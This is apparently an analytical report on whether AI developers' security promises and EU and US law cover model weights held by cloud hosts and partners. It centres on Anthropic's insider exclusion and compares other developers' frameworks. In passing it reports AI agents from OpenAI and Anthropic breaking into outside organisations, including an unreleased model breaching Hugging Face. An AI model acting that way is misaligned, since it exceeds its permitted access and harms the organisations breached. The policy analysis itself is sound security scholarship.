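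- For models at this level of ability, he worried mostly about individuals and small groups of terrorists. Theft by a large cloud company would not noticeably increase that risk, though it could with more capable models.
- He doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more advanced.

Of these arguments, the one about terrorists is the best guide to what Anthropic should spend money on. Google and Microsoft are unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, with or without Claude. However, the same is true of almost any company that steals trade secrets, and Anthropic put corporate espionage teams in scope anyway. Whatever its reason was, it seems to apply at least as much to a host that competes with Anthropic in AI.

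Karnofsky's doubts about motive are also reasonable. They are relevant to how much a gap in the promise matters, but they don't show that there is no gap.

### How many people the insider clause covers

The two sides disagreed most sharply over who counts as a sophisticated insider. Habryka and the people he consulted had assumed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people. He estimated that the number would be 2,000 to 3,000 if the exclusion also covered everyone at the hosts with access to the relevant systems.

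Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would have more insiders than its partners, and that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy's definition refers to access to *systems that process* weights, not authorised access to the weights themselves, so it includes many people at a data centre. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking colleagues he wasn't sure why the policy was worded as it was.

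So there are at least three ways to read the clause:

| Who the clause excludes | Rough number | Who remains in scope at a cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights | 50 to 100, as Habryka assumed | All of the host's staff, including executives |
| Anyone authorised to access the weights, whoever employs them | Unknown, but mostly at Anthropic, according to Karnofsky | Staff who can reach the machines but have no authorisation to access the weights |
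| Anyone with access to systems that process weights, whoever employs them | 2,000 to 3,000, as Habryka estimated | Only staff who have no access to those machines |

If the clause covers only Anthropic's staff, the company has promised to protect its weights from the staff of its cloud hosts. It can keep that promise only if the hosts' machines prevent their operator from reading the weights, or if Anthropic can detect an attempt in time. Anthropic would need to show that at least one of these conditions holds at every host, and Habryka's argument succeeds for any host where it can't.

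Excluding only people with authorised access to the weights does not answer the argument against Anthropic. A technician who copies a machine's memory on an executive's orders isn't authorised to access the weights, and the executive probably isn't either, so both would still be in scope. Habryka made this point after Karnofsky had explained what he meant. Karnofsky thought that people who could log in to the same machines without authorisation would find it quite difficult to take the weights, though he wasn't personally confident of that.

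If the exclusion covers everyone with access to the systems, Anthropic keeps its promise, but the promise protects against much less. That reading also fits badly with Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, that only a relatively small number of employees could steal a model. And criminals often get in by taking over an insider's account, so another commenter doubted that a company could be highly protected against organised crime while leaving so many insiders out. Anthropic could answer that its promise still covers criminals who use stolen logins. But it would then have to defend against misuse of accounts whose real owners it doesn't promise to stop.

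On the text alone, Habryka has the better case. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", the changelog refers to employees, and partners' environments have their own requirement. The main evidence against him is that the footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access, without mentioning an employer. RAND's usage doesn't help much. A commenter who searched its report found one phrase, "e.g., company employees", that implies other kinds of insider, but almost everywhere else RAND mentions only employees. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge chosen by both sides would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the odd one, but he wasn't sure it was right either.

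Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decides what it means, not a neutral judge, and the company aims to clarify the wording in the next update. The policy provides for an outside review roughly once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess the results. These arrangements make it hard to show that Anthropic broke the promise, but they also mean that the company owed its readers a clarification, which Karnofsky said he would argue for.

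### What Anthropic has published since

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) explained that it could put ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but might find higher levels, such as RAND's SL5, impossible without collective action. The new policy relies on two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes the protections in place.

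The February Risk Report keeps the ASL-3 label and restates what the standard covers. The standard still covers corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders, who are defined almost as before. Anthropic again doesn't say whether another company's employee can count as an insider. The report's summary also drops the requirement to document how models in partners' environments meet the standard. This is part of Anthropic's move away from lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid.

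Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also changed. In 2025 it argued that its models were not dangerous enough to need protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. Readers could take the earlier explanation to mean that the gap was harmless, whereas in the later one Anthropic admitted a limit on what it can do.

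The report also describes ten security controls, which give some idea of whom Anthropic is guarding against. They include:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to the weights
- a rule that only devices managed by Anthropic can log in to systems containing weights
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
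- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved networks.

Most of these controls work on accounts, devices and networks that Anthropic administers. They would hinder a hacker with a stolen password or an employee acting alone. A data-centre technician who opens a server doesn't need an Anthropic account, so the login rules would not apply. Another control stops anyone writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, but it uses the cloud's policy system, which the host runs. Anthropic had reported adding more than 100 controls for ASL-3, so the list is only a selection, and the unlisted controls may do more against a host's staff.

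Anthropic has revised the policy three times since February. Version 3.1, in April, clarified two passages that readers had found unclear, one on AI research and one on the company's freedom to pause development. Neither passage concerned insiders, and Anthropic doesn't mention insiders or cloud hosts in its summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3.

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the report's appendix on weight security. The appendix has the familiar scope, which includes cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage but excludes sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers. Anthropic adds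 that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop the excluded attackers.

The appendix also gives reasons to expect that protecting the weights will get harder. As Anthropic adds computing capacity, it spreads its models across providers that the commentary describes as "at uneven security maturity". This is the closest the company has come to conceding Habryka's starting point, that its security depends on its hosts. Models are also improving faster than defences. Theft becomes more attractive, too, as Anthropic closes off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, for instance by verifying customers more strictly and making its outputs less useful for training imitations.

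According to the same commentary, Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation because of its skill at hacking. The two products differ in the filters around the model. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights from a cloud host would therefore have Mythos 5 without the filters, so a host that serves only Fable 5 still has to protect the weights of Mythos 5.

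It is hard to tell how well the August controls work. ai.rud.is counts ten controls, the same as in February, but reports that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without revealing which. In February, only one control had a marked redaction, the rule about a second employee's approval. The increase might mean that Anthropic knows of more weaknesses, or just that the private version is more candid. An outside reviewer could help to settle this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, has had the power to request one since April. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the Trust had not done so and thought it should next time.

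Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". The company aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. On 19 October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building its own data centres and running more of its software on "bare metal". Software run this way is installed directly on a machine, without the layer that a cloud company normally uses to divide the machine between customers. With this setup, Anthropic depends less on the host's software but has to secure more of the system itself.

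These goals could reduce the number of outsiders with access to the weights. In a data centre it controls, Anthropic can choose the guards, install the cameras and keep the access logs, safeguards Habryka doubted it had. But the stated reason for the new goals is Anthropic's own building programme, and it is unclear how far they apply to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft sites that his argument was about.

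Another project on the roadmap explored running models on isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some systems that serve models into isolated environments in the near future. It had focused less on physical security in this work, so the prototypes do little to protect against a host's own technicians.

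## Checking what other developers' safety frameworks say about weights held elsewhere

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its partners must have equivalent security controls, but the newest frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia contain no comparable rule for weights that another organisation holds. These frameworks explain some of how each company guards its own copy, but not whether the same protection applies to a copy at a cloud host or licensee.

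A safety framework is a public document in which a developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it would take if a model had them. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The precautions usually include safeguards on how people use the model and security for the weights, but this section covers only security.

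### What each developer promises

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, explains how it meets new legal requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The table therefore uses the newer one.

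Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the same title. The others are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February 2025), xAI's framework (2026, effective 30 June), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out Nvidia's approach.

| Developer | Security promised | Attackers named | Weights held elsewhere |
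|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | ASL-3 Security Standard | Criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and basic insiders, among others; excludes sophisticated insiders and states that target it | Partners must have equivalent controls |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | A list of controls, with no level | Insiders | Silent on hosts, partners and licensees |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Level 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the model's abilities; all "recommended" | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, at Level 2+ | Silent |
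| Microsoft (February 2026) | Stronger measures for models it rates high or critical risk | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Silent; assumes that Microsoft runs the infrastructure |
| Amazon (February 2025) | A list of controls, with no level | Insiders and "advanced threat actors", as groups it monitors | Silent |
| xAI (June 2026) | A documented "Security Goal", with no level | Sophisticated non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored attackers | Silent; partners appear only as users of the model's features |
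| Nvidia (August 2025) | "Rigorous security protocols", with no level | None | Silent on closed weights |
| Meta (April 2026) | Not compared | State and non-state actors, in its scenarios for catastrophic harm | Not compared |

Meta announced its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), along with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The actors in the framework's scenarios are people who might use a model to cause a catastrophe. They may not be the people Meta expects to steal one, so the list of actors can't substitute for a security tier.

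Google DeepMind ties its security tiers to RAND's scale. It recommends Level 2+ for models that could add to severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures such as background checks, insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND first addresses insiders and criminal syndicates at SL3, so Level 2+ is meant to protect against some of the same attackers as SL3 but starts from a lower baseline. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

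However, Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals without its specific measures, so SL3 doesn't necessarily mean, for example, that only 20 people can copy the weights. It can also go ahead with a model secured below the recommended level if it judges the security adequate, perhaps because other developers protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes Level 2+ but criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

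The second qualification is a version of the weakest-holder argument. If a thief can get an equally capable model from a less careful company, extra security at Google protects the public less. The argument is stronger for a partner's copy of Google's own model, because the thief would get the same weights. Google DeepMind applies this argument to its competitors but doesn't discuss its partners.

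Microsoft bases its security measures on how dangerous it judges a model to be before safeguards. For high-risk models, these include encrypted weights, restricted access and simulated attempts to steal the weights. The attackers it names are similar to those RAND lists at SL3. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expects to need hardened workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave, but acknowledges these practices need further work.

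On paper, xAI aims highest, since its goal includes state-sponsored attackers and excludes no attackers. But its commitment is to keep a written goal that names state-sponsored attackers and to review it every year, and it doesn't publish how likely its defences are to stop them. Its controls are based on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information. xAI doesn't cite NIST's separate supplement for defending such information against advanced attackers.

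OpenAI lists controls, including encryption, approval by several people, screening of staff and outside audits. These are sensible, but hard to compare with a list of attackers. Approval by several people might stop one dishonest engineer but not an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that enforces it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, asked OpenAI to state which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic does. In the 2026 framework, OpenAI still names only insiders.

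OpenAI's frameworks come closest to mentioning hosts in a line about protecting the "hosting infrastructure" with access controls and inspections. OpenAI doesn't say who owns the sites or who inspects them. Outside its frameworks, it has promised partners testing its Astra model "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. This is one of the few public references to security at another organisation, but a recommendation is weaker than a flow-down clause unless a contract makes it compulsory.

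OpenAI lists its protections under "unreleased model weights", and Microsoft uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for "unreleased model weights" too, but neither company defines "unreleased". If it means unpublished, the protections cover every closed model, but if it means not yet on sale, they could lapse at about the time partners get their copies. The first meaning is much more likely, since neither company would plan to stop encrypting weights when a model launches.

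Nvidia's framework has little bearing on shared closed weights. Simkin and colleagues wrote that the company had no frontier models in development. In June 2026, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model it calls "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). Both statements can be true because Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, which excludes even the second-best model. If Nvidia built a model that met this definition, it would "initially" limit the weights to essential staff. Simkin and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer has fewer ways to reduce risk once customers can download a model.

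### Hosts that also develop models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish safety frameworks as developers, but they also host models that other companies developed. As written, the frameworks do not cover those models, with one exception at Microsoft.

Amazon limits its commitments to frontier models "developed by Amazon". *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to one of the company's own models. Google DeepMind defines a frontier model partly by comparison with "other Google models", which would make little sense if the category included another company's model, such as Claude. Microsoft says its framework governs "first party" development.

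Microsoft makes an exception for heavy fine-tuning. If it trains another developer's model further, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, it assesses the result for dangerous abilities and gives it at least baseline security. When it doesn't know the original figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The exception could apply to OpenAI's models, since Microsoft has rights to the weights. But fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than the threshold, and ordinary hosting wouldn't trigger the exception because it involves no further training.

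A hosted model can still benefit from the host's general security. Amazon describes controls that apply across its cloud:

- The people who build and run its data centres can't log in to the software on the machines.
- It logs and films physical access, and keeps the access records for at least ten years.
- Its AI servers use Nitro, a system designed so that no person can get into the main board or Nitro's own components.

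These measures would help protect Claude as well as Amazon's own models. However, Amazon describes them as its current practice, and the framework doesn't commit it to maintaining them for other developers. Amazon also has a security standard for the cloud accounts where it develops frontier models, but the framework doesn't extend it to accounts that only serve another company's model.

None of the three companies explains whose tier applies when the host's and the developer's differ. The most natural answer is the developer's, because the developer made a promise about those weights and the host's framework doesn't cover them. But that tier binds the host only if its contract with the developer includes it.

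The result depends on which company has the higher security standard. If the host's is higher, the weights are safer than the developer promised, though the host could relax its practices without breaking its own framework. If the developer's is higher and the contract requires the host to meet it, the host has to raise its security for that model. If the contract doesn't require this, the developer's published tier may be wrong for the host's copy, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

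Physical security makes it hard for a host to give every developer a different tier. AWS, for example, serves models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It can keep separate accounts, keys and approval rules for each, but models in the same building may share guards, doors and technicians. If they do, the host has to protect the whole building to the strictest developer's standard or keep that developer's machines apart.

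### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Claude Fable 5 is a useful test case because Anthropic developed it and AWS serves it through Bedrock from an account Anthropic can't access. Suppose a criminal group steals the login of an AWS engineer who maintains the service and uses it to try to copy the weights.

1. *Amazon's framework doesn't apply*, because Amazon didn't develop Claude. If the group went after one of Amazon's Nova models instead, the framework could apply.
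2. *Anthropic's standard does apply.* It covers criminal groups, and Anthropic has said that its protections extend to cloud deployments. This is therefore a theft that Anthropic has undertaken to guard against.
3. *AWS operates many of the controls that would have to stop it.* Amazon requires staff to log in again at least once a day with a hardware token, and requires two people for some sensitive operations. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the company also claims "industry-leading" protection for model weights in Mantle, a newer part of Bedrock. That goes beyond its earlier account of how Mantle protects customers' data, but it doesn't identify a security level or an attacker.
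4. *The contract has to connect the two.* Anthropic requires a second employee's approval before anyone gets access to weights on its own systems. Whether AWS must do the same for Claude depends on terms that neither company has published.

Anthropic's tier is what the public has been promised, but AWS's practice largely determines whether an attempt to steal the weights it holds would succeed. AWS may well meet or exceed Anthropic's standard, but no one can check this from the public documents.

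The answer changes if the engineer takes the weights willingly. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it commits to stop, and it hasn't settled whether a host's staff can count as such insiders. Amazon monitors its employees for insider threats, but its framework doesn't cover Claude. So it is possible that neither company has publicly committed to stopping this engineer.

The security standard for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud is even less clear. OpenAI's 2026 framework names no outside attackers. Microsoft's 2026 framework names some, but only for the models it covers, and it doesn't cover ordinary hosted models. The companies' private contract could set a strict standard for those copies, but neither framework does.

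### Whether the silence is reasonable

Developers have some good reasons not to disclose who holds their weights and how those holders protect them. A description of the locks, logs and approval rules at a particular host would help a thief plan an attack. Even a list of holders with their security levels would show thieves which holder is the easiest target. Contracts with hosts are normally confidential, and a host may not want other customers to see what it agreed to.

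Lawmakers have accepted part of this argument. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's frontier AI law lets developers redact transparency documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists publication of a developer's safety protocol, "often in redacted form", among the elements that state and international rules share.

But these are stronger reasons to withhold how a holder protects the weights than to withhold whether the developer's tier covers that holder. If a developer wrote that its tier applied to every readable copy, a thief would learn very little, because cloud companies already advertise the models they serve. Anthropic has published a requirement for partners without naming them or describing their defences. A marked redaction would also be better than silence, because readers would know that the developer had addressed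 the subject.

A security tier is very hard to check when the framework doesn't say which copies of the weights the tier covers. Suppose someone steals a Google model from a partner that was running it with weaker security than Level 2+. The partner's security fell short of Google's recommendation if that recommendation covers every copy, but not if it covers only Google's own systems. Google could choose either reading after the theft, so nobody could say beforehand what would count as failing to meet the recommendation.

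Audits don't solve this on their own, because an auditor examines only the systems within the audit's scope. OpenAI could pass all its security audits while a licensee that nobody had examined kept a readable copy of the weights. The critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for transparent outside audits, or at least for the results of attempted attacks by competent testers. Both would be valuable, but the auditors and testers would need to know about every holder.

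Developers therefore have good reason to withhold technical details, but little reason to withhold the scope of their security tiers. A developer could publish which attackers its tier is meant to stop, whether the tier covers every copy of the weights, and any exceptions by type of holder. It could show the contracts and the locations of copies to an auditor in confidence. Until a developer does this, it is safest to assume that its tier applies only to its own systems and to treat the security of any other copy as unknown.

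## Checking what the law requires when someone else holds the weights

A developer that leaves partners' copies out of its safety framework still has the same legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to keep those models secure, with no exception for copies on other companies' machines. California, New York and Illinois have weaker laws, which mostly require a developer to publish its safety practices and follow them.

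All of these laws bind the developer. A cloud host or licensee has few or no duties under them for a model that someone else developed, even if it controls the building, the machines and the staff. The developer therefore needs a contract that requires the holder to protect the weights.

### The EU duty falls on the developer

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models that can handle many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

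When Claude runs in an Amazon data centre, its physical infrastructure is Amazon's servers, doors and cameras. Article 55 does not distinguish between infrastructure the developer owns and infrastructure it rents. Neither does the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, which names model theft and accidental leaks as threats and lists securing servers and controlling physical access as possible safeguards. If less protection were "adequate" where a developer has less control, as Anthropic could argue, any developer could lighten its duty by moving its models into another company's data centre.

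The host is not usually a provider. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* defines a provider as a party that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". AWS sells access to Claude, but Anthropic developed the model and puts its name on it. If someone stole Claude's weights from AWS, the Commission could pursue Anthropic under Article 55 but probably not AWS.

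A licensee can become a provider by changing the model enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and most licensees will stay far below that. Microsoft uses the same fraction in its rule for heavy fine-tuning.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers based outside Europe. Article 55 doesn't limit the security duty to copies on European servers, so a poorly secured copy in Texas could put a developer in breach.

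Hosts have some security duties of their own. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, and export controls or defence procurement rules can bind particular holders. But NIS2 sets a general standard for the host's services and doesn't require the host to stop the attackers a developer has promised to stop.

### The Code of Practice and its Security Goal

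Since "adequate" is vague, the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal standard, and those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025).

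The security rules are in Commitment 6 of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories promise adequate protection for "their models and their physical infrastructure". The second "their" could refer to the developers or the models. It probably refers to the models, because Article 55 covers the model's infrastructure and the Code exists to help developers comply with that article.

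Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it plans to stop. The goal has to include at least two groups:

- **Non-state outsiders.** The Code describes an operation by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This is very close to RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop.
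- **Insiders.** These are people or AI systems with access to "sensitive organisational resources". The examples include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the organisation.

The Code defines insiders by their access and doesn't mention who employs them, so a host's technician who can reach the weights arguably qualifies. Counting a host's staff as insiders therefore brings them within the Code's requirements, whereas in the dispute over Anthropic's policy it excluded them from the company's promise.

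Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated" insiders is awkward because it has signed the Code, which requires the Security Goal to include insiders. Anthropic could answer that the Code lets developers phase in protections as models become more capable, but that allowance doesn't extend to the Security Goal.

### Which controls a developer can manage alone

Appendix 4 of the Code lists measures for meeting the Security Goal. A developer can replace most of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective. Whether it can comply without placing obligations on its hosts depends mainly on who runs the software. A developer that rents machines can manage its own accounts and encryption, but it can't do this on a service like Amazon Bedrock because it has no access to the account where the model runs.

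| Measure in the Code | If the developer rents the machines | If a partner or licensee runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of all devices and locations that store the weights | Partly; the host knows which physical devices hold the files | No |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Mostly, within its own account | No |
| Encryption in transit and storage, with keys in a security chip | Mostly, if the host supplies the chip | Only in transit |
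| Decryption only for legitimate use, into temporary memory | Yes, through its own software | No |
| Trusted execution environments, "as appropriate" | Only if the host offers them | Only if the holder uses them |
| Data-centre entry for required staff only, with regular inspections | No | No |
| Approved list of people and software with access, checked every six months | For its own people and software | No |
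| Background checks on people who could reach the weights | For its own staff | No |
| Independent security reviews, where appropriate | For its own systems | No |

These answers assume that the contract is silent and that the holder volunteers nothing.

The Code requires the registry to cover every device, which can be difficult when the weights are in cloud storage. Cloud storage services commonly keep several copies of a file on different disks and move them without telling the customer. A developer might know that its weights are in Amazon's Ohio region without knowing which machines they are on. It could argue that a record of accounts and regions is enough, since the objective is to account for every copy. That argument fails if a partner can make its own copies, because the developer will learn about them only if the partner reports them.

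Physical access is the clearest case, because Anthropic's software can't decide who enters an Amazon building or inspect the racks for unfamiliar devices. Anthropic can get Amazon to agree to those controls, use hardware that makes physical access to the machine much less useful to a thief, or keep the weights somewhere else.

Trusted execution environments could reduce this dependence, because the hardware can send the developer a signed statement about what is running. But the Code calls for them only "as appropriate", and the holder still has to buy the right machines and turn on the protection.

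A developer can plausibly comply with the Code's rule on background checks without vetting the host's staff, even though the Code's general definition of an insider seems to include them. The rule covers "employees and contractors" without specifying whose, but its objective is to catch people who seek "work-related access with the Signatory", and a technician who works for the host isn't seeking work with the developer. A developer that wants the host's staff vetted has to require it in its contract with the host.

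The Code's objective for outside reviews is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer with a strong security team might decide it doesn't need a review. Even if it hires a reviewer, the Code gives that person no right to enter a host's premises. The same problem affects red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, because testing the locks at a data centre without the owner's permission may be a crime.

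The Code does not explicitly require a flow-down clause. A recital comes closest, with signatories recognising the importance of working with licensees and acknowledging that this may involve agreements to share information. But a developer with readable copies of its weights at other companies can't achieve several of the Code's objectives without those companies' help, so it will probably need such a clause to comply.

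The Code gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a way to find out what public frameworks leave unclear. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office could therefore ask Google whether Google's Security Goal covers a partner's copy of the weights, even if Google never tells the public.

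### When Commitment 6 stops applying

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model, since a thief would then gain little by stealing the weaker one.

The exemption will matter more as models age. Several partners may still hold copies of a developer's model from last year when a better open model comes out, and from then on the Code no longer requires the developer to protect those copies. The comparison may be hard, because a closed model could be worse than the open one at most tasks but better at biology, for example. The Code doesn't explain how to compare models in that case.

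The exemption also applies only to the Code. Article 55 has no equivalent, so a developer that relied on the exemption might still have to persuade the Commission that its protection was adequate. A contract that required only "the security measures in Commitment 6" would also be risky for the developer, because the holder's duty could lapse on the day a rival published a better model, even if the developer still had commercial reasons to keep its weights secret.

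For models that aren't exempt, the developer's duty to protect the weights lasts until they are publicly downloadable or the developer has securely deleted them, even after the model is taken off the market. The duty covers any backup of a retired model that a partner keeps, so the developer needs a right to have the partner delete the backup and proof that the partner did so.

Appendix 4 refers to "unreleased model parameters", much as OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks do. The security duty continues until the parameters are published or deleted, so "unreleased" in the Code almost certainly means "not published" and covers a model that customers can use through an API.

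The Code doesn't specify who has to make the weights downloadable, so if a thief stole weights from one careless partner and put them online, the duty to protect every other copy could arguably end. The leak could also exempt any less capable model, whoever developed it. The Commission might well reject this reading, but it follows naturally from the text.

The developer would still have to report the theft. Signatories must make an initial report within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. They must then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five days start when the developer becomes aware, so if a licensee discovers a theft and says nothing for a month, the developer hasn't missed its deadline, but the AI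 Office hears about the theft a month late. Only a contract clause requiring the licensee to notify the developer promptly can prevent that delay.

### Who has signed and what the AI Office can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Nvidia are not on the list, so they would have to demonstrate compliance another way for any model that Article 55 covers.

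Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers, and their commitments cover "their models". Neither these commitments nor the companies' own frameworks require them to protect the models they host for others.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists what it can do:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to models to evaluate them
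- require a provider to correct problems or reduce risks
- in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled
- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so for now the AI Office has much less power over older models that partners still run.

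Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access can include the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation. If AWS owns the infrastructure and refuses to open it, Anthropic has still failed to provide access, and Wilson Sonsini warns that such a failure can itself lead to fines. A developer therefore needs its hosts to agree in advance to cooperate with the regulator.

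The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that would track its evaluators. That is reasonable for a confidential evaluation, but it conflicts with basic security practice, since hosts keep access logs partly to catch thieves. The developer also can't turn off logs on a partner's system. The developer and the host should agree beforehand on how to verify such a request, because someone planning to steal the weights might fake one. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission may also have access to the weights, and the regulation requires them to maintain their own security protocols.

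According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), which summarises press reports, says the Commission wants evidence of how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model and how they protect its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its data centres needs information from its hosts to answer fully about physical infrastructure.

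These requests for information are not findings that anyone broke the law. People who know of a problem can also contact the AI Office themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure reporting tool for people "working with" model providers, which may be broad enough to include a host's employees.

A Commission inquiry could affect copies that hosts hold before a model goes on sale. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations, in OpenAI's case from a testing environment. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to such tests, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

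If those lawyers are right, the same exclusion might cover weights held in a rented data centre during training. These can be a developer's most valuable weights, and a thief who took them would get a model that nobody else could yet use. But Recital 115 calls for protection across the model's whole life "if appropriate", and signatories of the Code accept that their risk management includes development before release. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a developer shouldn't rely on the Act to justify asking a training host for strict security, but it can put the requirement in the contract.

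### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

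Because SB 53 refers to both internal and external parties, a developer's framework must address the threat from a host's technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider. The wording also isn't limited to weights on the developer's own machines. But SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach, and doesn't set a minimum standard. A framework with a few general sentences on encryption and access control might be enough, even if it never mentioned partners.

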